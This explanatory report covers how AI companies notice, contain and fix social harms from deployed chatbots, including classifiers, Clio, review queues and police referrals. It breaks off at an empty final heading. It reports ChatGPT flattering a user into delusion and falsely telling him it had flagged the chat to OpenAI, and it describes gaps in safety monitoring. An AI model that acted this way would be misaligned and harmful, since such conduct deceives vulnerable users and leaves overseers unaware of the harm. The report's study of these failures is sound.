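# How AI companies respond to new social harms from deployed systems, and whether they can keep pace

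## What does rapid response to harms from deployed AI involve?

Companies test AI chatbots and image generators before releasing them to the public, but some of the harms these products cause are discovered only once many people use them. Rapid response means noticing such a harm, containing it and starting to repair it within hours to weeks, usually while the product stays in use.

Rapid response can involve withdrawing a feature, as OpenAI did in a small case in the summer of 2025. Its chatbot ChatGPT let people share a conversation by link and tick a box that made it visible to search engines. Many ticked it without meaning to publish anything, as Willison noted in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (2025). Journalists at Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025),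 and OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. Removing conversations that search engines had already indexed would take longer, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*.

A deployed system is an AI model in public or customer use, together with its instructions, filters and product features. In the ChatGPT case, the problem came from a checkbox rather than the model. Social harm is harm to people or their relationships that arises from ordinary use or misuse of a deployed system. Examples include exposed private chats, flattery that feeds a user's delusions, emotional dependence on a chatbot and sexualised images of real people.

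Containment quickly reduces a harm without removing its cause. A lasting fix changes the model, product or policy to remove or durably reduce the cause. Deleting the checkbox contained the harm and fixed its cause for future chats, but few harms allow both in one step. Elon Musk's company xAI took separate steps with its chatbot, Grok. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) reported that by 3 January 2026 people were using a new Grok feature to undress women and children in photographs on a mass scale. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still made pictures for anyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). This was only partial containment, since the tool could still produce the images, although for fewer people.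 X did not announce measures to stop Grok undressing real people until 14 January, according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026).

### The layers a company can change

A message to a chatbot passes through several layers. The product checks the user's account and applies any limits on it. It then sends the message to the model along with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. How the model replies depends heavily on post-training, the later training that shapes its behavior with users. Classifiers, which are models that label messages or accounts, for example as possible self-harm, check both users' messages and the model's replies. A company can intervene at any of these points, and how fast it can respond depends largely on which one it chooses.

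| Layer | What the company does | Rough time | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account access | Warns or bans users, caps their use, closes a feature to an age group | Minutes to days | The model's behaviour with everyone else |
| Product features | Removes an option, adds a banner, builds parental controls | Hours or days to remove, weeks or months to build | The model's behaviour |
| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions | Hours to days | The trained tendency that the instructions work against |
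| Classifiers | Writes instructions for a labelling model, or trains a new one | Days if instructions suffice, weeks if training is necessary | Whatever the classifier misses |
| Post-training | Returns to an earlier version, or trains the model further | Hours or days to return, weeks to months to train | Often the underlying ability |

These times are order-of-magnitude estimates, inferred from how each layer works and from published cases. A company with slow approvals can take far longer to make even a small change.

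Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, combines two of the layers. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run alongside the main conversation, each designed to detect a specific type of harm. When one detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, the software can immediately add instructions to Claude's system prompt, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply. Anthropic can therefore respond to a known harm within seconds. An unfamiliar harm may need a new classifier, which takes research as well as engineering, because the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) using little computing power and without interfering with harmless conversations.

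Companies can add product features that work around a model's weakness without fixing it. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined when Claude might give out-of-date information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed users with voting questions to TurboVote. More elaborate features need supporting systems. For example, the parental controls described in OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* include alerts about possible self-harm, which require a detection system as well as a settings page.

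Removing a feature is less work, and *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes companies doing so within days of launch. But removal can still be slow. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters months after it had promised parental controls in response to reports of sexual conversations with minors, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. Closing a feature to one age group probably doesn't take months of engineering, so most of that delay seems to have been spent deciding whether to do it.

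Post-training changes the model's behaviour itself, but it is slow because changing one tendency can shift answers on quite different subjects, so the company has to test the whole model again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. That is the upper end of the range, since GPT-4 was an entirely new model. A rollback, which replaces a model version with an earlier one, is quicker. OpenAI used one in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

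### Who does the work

Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the company's usage policy, detects violations and acts on them. Other companies call such a group trust and safety, or safety systems. The team includes people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They write the policy with five kinds of harm in mind (physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy) and consult outside specialists, such as the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine on conversations about self-harm. They work with separate fine-tuning teams to change the model's training, so addressing a harm that calls for post-training needs the time and agreement of a second group.

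Within the team, enforcement analysts specialise by type of harm. In July 2026 Anthropic was hiring them for chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Threat intelligence investigators look for patterns across many accounts and watch the forums where abusers trade methods. Anthropic has also announced a research group that works on jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and on better monitoring. Another group, Safeguards Labs, tests new protections on past data and then on a portion of live traffic before they go into general use, according to the advertisement for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*. A fuller copy of that advertisement on The Rundown AI mentions neighbouring subteams for account abuse and for model behaviour, meaning how Claude acts with users.

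Rapid response also requires someone to coordinate the work at any hour. Anthropic's advertisement for an *Incident Response Manager, Enforcement* says the manager runs the on-call rota, keeps the runbooks (step-by-step instructions for whoever is on shift) and coordinates decisions across policy, legal, product and communications staff. The manager also oversees referrals to the police and to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material. An advertisement describes what a company wants, but this one also points to the strain on staff, with its mention of automation "that lets a small team cover a growing surface area". The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" reviewing ChatGPT messages at OpenAI could not keep up.

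People often loosely call all of this the work of "the security team". Strictly, a security team protects a company's computers, data and model files from intruders. Yet OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced the end of ChatGPT's search option, although nobody had broken into anything and users had ticked the box themselves. The distinction matters in practice because a team dealing with emotional dependence, unlike a security incident team, has no adversary to shut out. The user is willing and the product works as designed.

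### Where the practice comes from

Much of the vocabulary, including "runbooks" and "on-call rotas", comes from computer security. A 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides the handling of a security incident into preparation; detection and analysis; containment and recovery; and follow-up. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies this sequence to AI agents, which act through software tools, because existing protections for agents dealt almost entirely with prevention. Its software detects an incident, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and then writes a rule to block a repeat. Each step succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests on three types of agent.

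The rest came from social media moderation: published rules, automated labelling with human review, and account bans. OpenAI and Anthropic also both adopted the social media practice of comparing uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material.

Neither content moderation nor security engineering fits exactly. Moderators can delete posts that users wrote, but a chatbot company's own model writes half of every conversation. A model's tendency to please users also doesn't come from a single line of code that a security engineer could patch. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, judges that established incident practice already suits data leaks and privacy breaches, which would make the ChatGPT search leak an easy case, but that manipulated inputs and misaligned behaviour lack clear methods of detection or repair.

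OpenAI contributed an argument for planning to repair systems after release. In 2019 it at first withheld its model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. From June 2020 it let developers use GPT-3 through a controlled service, starting with a private trial. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared for political influence campaigns, but found and stopped hundreds of people attempting many other kinds of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and the acting out of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated texts because it thought propagandists would want long articles, but a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations. The company took longer to act on kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

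OpenAI drew on this experience to argue for gradual release, or iterative deployment. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," so a company should release systems to a steadily broadening group, watch how people use them and improve the safeguards. Altman added in the Senate testimony that people and institutions need time to adjust to more capable AI. A later OpenAI statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, connects the argument to a view of AI progress as continuous, in which each system resembles the last and lessons from current systems make later ones safer.

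The GPT-3 record supports the claim that real use reveals misuse that planners miss. However, the record is OpenAI's own account of a developer service in which it reviewed uses and limited their volume. Gradual release protects people only if a harm appears while there are still few users and is fixed before their number grows. People disagree about whether AI progress still leaves time for that.

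### The "Deployment corrections" framework

In September 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adapted established security practices into a plan for AI developers, *Deployment corrections*. They designed it for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. They limited it to models that a company serves itself, because a company cannot enforce restrictions on a model that anyone can download.

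Their toolkit has five kinds of correction. A company can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can cap how often people use the model. It can restrict capabilities or features, for instance by filtering outputs, and it can forbid high-stakes uses. The last resort is to shut the model down. They also caution that using human feedback to train away a dangerous capability steers a model away from bad outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them. This matters for social harms too.

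The process around the toolkit has four stages. In preparation, staff list the threats and decide what should trigger a correction and who may order one. The framework cites Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line halt production, as a model for sharing that authority. In monitoring and analysis, staff gather data, separate real incidents from false alarms, and pass the serious ones to people with more expertise or authority. In execution, they apply the correction, alert government and industry partners, and move customers who depend on the model to a fallback. In recovery and follow-up, they repair the model, restore service, and revise the plan.

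In the framework, O'Brien and colleagues also feared that companies would grow less willing to pull models once other businesses had built on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it generated false information. Few customers could have come to depend on either model in that time.

Some parts of the plan work better than others for social harms. Evidence that someone is designing a pathogen is a clear trigger for a response, but no single flattering reply is an emergency, and the researchers found it unclear how to assess deployed models for "less acute risks". Blocking a user makes sense when the user is a spammer, but much less sense when the user is the person being hurt.

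Public uptake was slow. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restated the idea and stressed that corrections depend on preset thresholds and continuous logging. That December, an article in Tech Policy Press (2024) found no detailed, actionable response plans in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A year later, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) sorted 831 measures from 13 frameworks in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* and gave incident response its own category, so the idea at least had become standard. *AI Security Priorities* was still calling for standard, tested playbooks in July 2026. Anthropic's references to runbooks suggest that companies may well have good private playbooks, but outsiders cannot judge them.

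Organisations' public responses to incidents are also messier than any toolkit. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to classify the responses in 6,893 media-reported incidents. They had to add four categories, including legal action and "Avoidance & Denial", to an existing list of mitigations, and more than three-quarters of the incidents involved at least one response from the added categories. Their data show which responses the press reported, but not whether anyone carried them out or whether they worked.

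### Four intervals

"How fast did the company respond?" has several answers, depending on where the clock starts and stops. Four intervals keep them apart:

- Time to notice runs from the first occurrence of the harm in public use until someone at the company recognises it as a problem.
- Time to contain runs from that recognition until the first measure that reduces the harm.
- Time to fix runs from the same recognition until a lasting fix is in use.
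- Time to verify runs from the arrival of the fix until there is good evidence that the harm has fallen and stayed down. For most social harms that means evidence about prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which the harm appears in a given period.

By 3 January, a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards". xAI partially contained the harm six days after that date and announced a fuller remedy after eleven. Both figures are minimum response times, because xAI's staff may have known about the problem earlier. Verification time can't be counted from the announcement, because it starts when a working fix reaches users. Time to notice is the hardest of the four to measure, because it starts before anyone at the company knows about the harm.

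## How do companies notice a harm they were not looking for?

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and was revealing deep truths about the universe to them. Altman passed the emails to several senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said that this "got it on our radar" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times).

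OpenAI already had an investigations team, but it was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. Nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. So although OpenAI held the conversations, it learned of the problem from emails to its leaders, and it could not tell from those emails how many other people were having similar conversations.

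Most detection tools look for harms that someone has already defined. Companies have to learn about other harms from complaints, journalists, lawsuits, outside researchers, or software that sorts conversations without searching for a specific harm. Each of these sources tends to miss particular harms.

### Warnings before 2025

Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence five years earlier. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's language model through the company's developer service. Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about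 eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

Staff argued over whether to let Replika use the model. Some thought it risky, while others said adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule covered the erotic messages but not the dependence that had worried Krueger, which may be one reason nobody was monitoring for dependence when ChatGPT became popular. Krueger told the newspaper that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

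Another warning came in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. In 2024, outside testers who tried ChatGPT's advanced voice mode before its release thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" at the end of testing. This led OpenAI to begin its first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being.

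### The OpenAI–MIT study

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel projects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One examined ordinary use of voice mode by comparing a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day of the study. The researchers received 4,076 survey responses in November 2024. They also ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them.

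Each of the 25 classifiers was a written question to a language model, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 were narrower and ran only on conversations that a related broad classifier had flagged, which made it practical to process millions of chats.

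The other project was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. They gave each person a ChatGPT account set to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and asked them to hold personal conversations, work on practical questions or talk about anything, which made nine combinations. Participants used the account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, according to the companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

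The type of voice and the type of conversation had mixed effects. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising less. The clearest pattern was that the people who used ChatGPT most saw the largest falls in contact with others and reported more dependence and problematic use. In the data on ordinary use, most power users rarely triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

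The trial can't establish that long use caused these outcomes, because the researchers assigned the voice and the task but participants chose how long to talk. Those who began with less social contact tended to use ChatGPT more, although that correlation was weak (−0.09, compared with −0.22 between time spent and the change in social contact). The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so even the average changes may have had other causes. It relied on self-reports, and 28 days may be too short for emotional effects to develop. About three in five recruits did not finish, and the classifiers worked only on English text.

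The most useful finding for detection is that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of users. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on such a small group may not show up in platform-wide averages or samples. A company that tracks average satisfaction could therefore see nothing wrong while a few heavy users got steadily worse.

### What classifiers miss

The study also gave OpenAI working classifiers for some of the behaviour behind the March emails. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran them on the chat logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe over about 300 hours of conversation that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Futurism reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had classifiers that could spot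 the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Adler tested a single transcript that was already known to have ended badly, so his results don't show how often the same classifiers would flag harmless, enthusiastic chats.

A lawsuit alleges a similar gap for self-harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and flagged 377 for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. It says Raine's final photograph, which showed preparations for suicide, received a self-harm score of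 0%.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court reply, the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats, which needed more context. These points concern the cause of death and how to read the conversations, so they could all be true even if the flag counts are accurate.

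If the counts are accurate, OpenAI's software was recording one user's distress about three months before the emails reached Altman. That would fit the New York Times account, since software can score messages without any investigator looking at the scores. Detection helps only if a flag leads to action, such as human review or, in some cases, a referral to the police.

The alleged flags also illustrate two weaknesses of scoring messages one at a time. An alarming rise from two flags a week to twenty is visible only to someone who counts flags per person over several months. And software that ignores the conversation around a photograph can rate it as harmless. OpenAI has since acknowledged that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

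Anthropic looks for patterns across a user's interactions with a method called hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic describes using this to detect possible hacking and misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. Both uses involve a suspected abuser, and it is less clear how well the method would identify a user who is slowly becoming unwell.

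### Why rare harms swamp a detector

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave the company's first estimates of how common these problems were. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

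These are estimates of possible signs in conversations, and they don't measure how many people ChatGPT made worse. Some of the people who showed signs would have been ill without it. OpenAI cautioned that the figures might change significantly as its methods improved. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range includes people who might be vulnerable even if they show no signs in a given week.

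When a harm is rare, individual cases are hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users are affected, and that a detector flags 90% of affected people (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These accuracy figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any company's system.

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
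|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 504,000 | 7,994,400 | 8,498,400 |
| Not flagged | 56,000 | 791,445,600 | 791,501,600 |
| All users | 560,000 | 799,440,000 | 800,000,000 |

The detector flags about 8.5 million people, of whom only about 6% are true cases. It wrongly flags just 1% of unaffected users, but that 1% far outnumbers the true cases. At ten minutes per person, reviewing a week's flags would take about 1.4 million hours, or about 35,000 full-time staff. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut the flags to 1.3 million and the staff to about 5,400, and roughly 39% of the flags would then be correct.

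A company can reduce false alarms by flagging only the most obvious cases, but it then misses more of the people in trouble. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases.

Noticing that a harm exists takes far less work than finding everyone affected by it. A random sample of 100,000 users would contain about 70 affected people. The same detector would flag about 1,060 people in that sample, including 63 of the 70, and four or five reviewers could check them all in a week. OpenAI could probably have run a check of this size in March 2025, but it had not decided to look for distress or defined what to look for.

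### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a tool for finding patterns that nobody has defined in advance. It is called Clio, and it sorts large numbers of conversations by theme so that staff can look through the themes without reading the chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes down certain attributes, called facets, such as the topic, leaving out private details. Software works out simpler facets directly, such as the number of turns.
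2. Another model converts each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups. It picks a set of central points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. A model looks at sample conversations from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
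4. Clio collects the groups, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings. An analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to narrower ones.
5. The analyst explores the results on a map and can colour the groups by other attributes, such as how fast they are growing or how a safety classifier scored them.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum group size.

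Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations drift between topics more than chats written to fit a category, so accuracy in practice may be lower. Clio is cheap to run, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its policies, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Staff also ran Clio to look for misuse they hadn't foreseen, both after Anthropic released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could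 operate a computer and before that year's US elections. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy forbids.

Clio can also expose mistakes in classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two mostly agreed across groups of conversations (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats the Claude model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal a harm that both the model and the classifiers overlook.

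A tool like Clio might still have missed the conversations behind the March emails. Suppose a user spends weeks developing a mistaken theory of physics while the chatbot praises it. The tool might describe the topic as "develop a new physics theory" and group the chat with those of students and hobbyists. To find the harm, an analyst would have to choose a different facet, such as whether the chatbot endorsed claims without evidence, and would probably do so only after suspecting a problem.

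Clio can also miss rare harms. If a harm appeared in one conversation in 10,000, a run of 100,000 conversations would include about ten examples, too few to meet a minimum group size of 50. A run of 500,000 would include about 50 and cost less than $250 at the published rate, but the algorithm might scatter those examples across several groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, can't determine what a user intends, and can't observe what happens after the conversation ends. It also can't prove that a harm is absent.

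Anthropic's later work combines grouping with classifiers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how AI use might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. The researchers had a model summarise conversations from Claude's user-feedback data, grouped the summaries, and used the groups and their own reasoning to define the patterns they wanted to measure. Automated screening of about 1.5 million interactions from one week in December 2025 then selected 110,233 for closer analysis, and nobody read the raw chats. Grouping helped the researchers describe the problem in detail, but they had already decided to study people's loss of control.

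Outside researchers may get less complete data than the company has. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used Clio's analysis of 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. That is reasonable for a study of everyday use, but it probably removed some of the chats most relevant to misuse.

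### Complaints, journalists and courts

Users complain quickly when a fault annoys them. When OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, people objected immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. But users who enjoy the flattery, or have come to believe it, have little reason to complain. In trials before the release, users had preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily, so a company relying on those measures would have mistaken the harm for an improvement.

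Brooks tried to alert OpenAI, but the company's support staff failed to grasp how serious the situation was, according to Fortune. *"AI妄想症"正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune's Chinese edition, reports that ChatGPT had also falsely told Brooks several times that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. A user who is told this may believe that the company already knows about the problem when ChatGPT has reported nothing.

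Journalists can connect cases that a support desk handles separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Such a count shows that a harm is real and can be severe, but not how common it is or how often ChatGPT caused it, because reporters hear mainly about dramatic cases in which someone is willing to talk. Milder dependence, which may affect far more people, is less likely to make the news.

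Lawsuits can reveal details that a company would otherwise keep private, but they come late. Raine's parents sued in August 2025, more than four months after their son's death. They say they would never have known of ChatGPT's role if they hadn't searched his devices. A harm is more likely to reach court if it causes a serious injury and leaves a record, and if someone finds that record and can pay for a lawyer or persuade one to take the case. Both sides also select evidence that helps them win.

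Even so, lawsuits continue to reveal new cases. In October 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father told KQED (2026), in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that the family lives in Lebanon. A company that relied on American news and complaints in English could easily overlook a case like this.

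### Outside tests and bug bounties

Outside researchers can test a chatbot without waiting for someone to be hurt. In August 2025, a RAND Corporation study found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally avoided answering the riskiest questions about suicide, such as requests for instructions, but were inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still do harm (Associated Press in Fortune, 2025). Such tests are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare across companies.

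However, tests that ask separate questions can miss harms that build up over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer conversations. Raine's parents point to test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. By their reading, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns.

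One solution is to test models on conversations that went wrong. Researchers at Stanford built DelusionEval from the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They give a model one of 589 histories, each the earlier part of a real conversation, and examine how it replies. Some behaviours linked to delusions are less common in larger and newer models, but rates remain high. The method recreates long conversations well, but the 18 participants may not resemble other users, and researchers can collect such transcripts only after people have been harmed.

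Companies also invite outsiders to look for faults. Anthropic, for example, runs a bug bounty that pays people who find ways past its safeguards. Bounties work well for jailbreaks, because a successful attack is easy to demonstrate and the payment gives the finder a reason to report it. They are poorly suited to detecting emotional dependence, which can develop over months of friendly conversation without anyone bypassing a safeguard.

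## What happens after a conversation is flagged?

On 28 April 2026, OpenAI published an explanation of how it handles conversations that its software flags for possible violence. Eleven weeks earlier, a ChatGPT user whose account the company had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The software had flagged that user's chats about eight months before the attack, and employees had discussed whether to call the police. The arguments and lawsuits since the attack are mostly about what OpenAI did with the information it had.

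### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated tools, including classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), first flag messages. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour. Software can detect an alarming phrase but may not be able to distinguish a novelist from a would-be attacker. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules, or send it for closer examination.

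OpenAI says it aims to cut off access immediately if the offence merits a ban. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Most cases end there, even when the ban is for violence, and nobody outside the company hears about them.

Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, rating the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

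OpenAI handles users in distress differently. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification. The company tells them only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe, and they can't read the chats. In April, OpenAI said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify when they might need support.

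Such a notice could alert a family that has no other way of knowing a chatbot is involved. In Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), reporters from The Observer describe Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker who became convinced in spring 2025 that Grok was alive. Jim's family saw that he was ill, called paramedics and took him to several hospitals. But they didn't suspect the chatbot and encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. A message from xAI might have changed that, but only if the company had recognised the delusion and Jim had chosen a contact before he became ill. Parental notices have a similar gap, since they reach only families who have linked their accounts.

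OpenAI's April account doesn't give figures for how many conversations it flags or how long they wait for a reviewer. It also doesn't identify who makes the final decision to call the police, a question that became important in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Anthropic also makes police referrals. Its advertisement for an incident response manager lists them among the duties but doesn't give the criteria, so outsiders can't use it to compare the two companies' thresholds.

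### How the rules changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) describes an earlier version of the company's policy, which differs from the later version in several ways.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of threats to others | A "small team" that can ban accounts | Trained reviewers, with a deeper investigation of serious cases |
| Police referral | OpenAI "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI notifies police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
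| Signs of a plan | Not specified | The user need not have stated a target, means and timing |
| Self-harm | No police referral, to respect privacy | Crisis resources and possible notice to linked parents, with no mention of police referral |
| Trusted contacts | Under study | Promised "soon" for adults |

The new wording about signs of a plan is probably the most important change. Someone preparing an attack may ask a chatbot about weapons without mentioning a place or date, and a reviewer who waited for all the details would miss that person.

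However, OpenAI kept the word "imminent", which usually suggests hours or days. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the flagged chats, so the April rule, read strictly, might not have led to a report either. OpenAI calls its criteria "flexible". Flexibility lets reviewers use their judgment in cases the rules don't cover, but it also makes it hard for users to predict what the company will report, and for anyone else to tell afterwards whether it followed its policy.

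The August policy described human review only for threats to other people, which may also help explain how the flags in Adam Raine's case were handled. If his parents' count of 377 flagged messages is accurate, it's possible that no reviewer was assigned to read them. Parental controls have since brought human reviewers into some self-harm cases, but only for teenagers with linked accounts.

### How much a small team can read

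The OpenAI review team had to search through millions of messages and could not keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center investigation. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt like she was reading people's diaries for a living.

When a harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber true cases, so a small team can't read everything the software flags. The software therefore has to rank the flagged conversations, which determines which ones a person sees and in what order. A case ranked too low may wait for days or never be read. To shorten the queue, the company can hire more reviewers, let a model do more of the first reading, or flag fewer conversations, but flagging fewer means that more people's conversations never reach a reviewer.

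How much a delay matters depends on the harm. A person in a suicidal crisis may act within hours, so a review the next day can be too late. People planning an attack may take weeks or months, which gives reviewers more time but also makes the danger look less imminent.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

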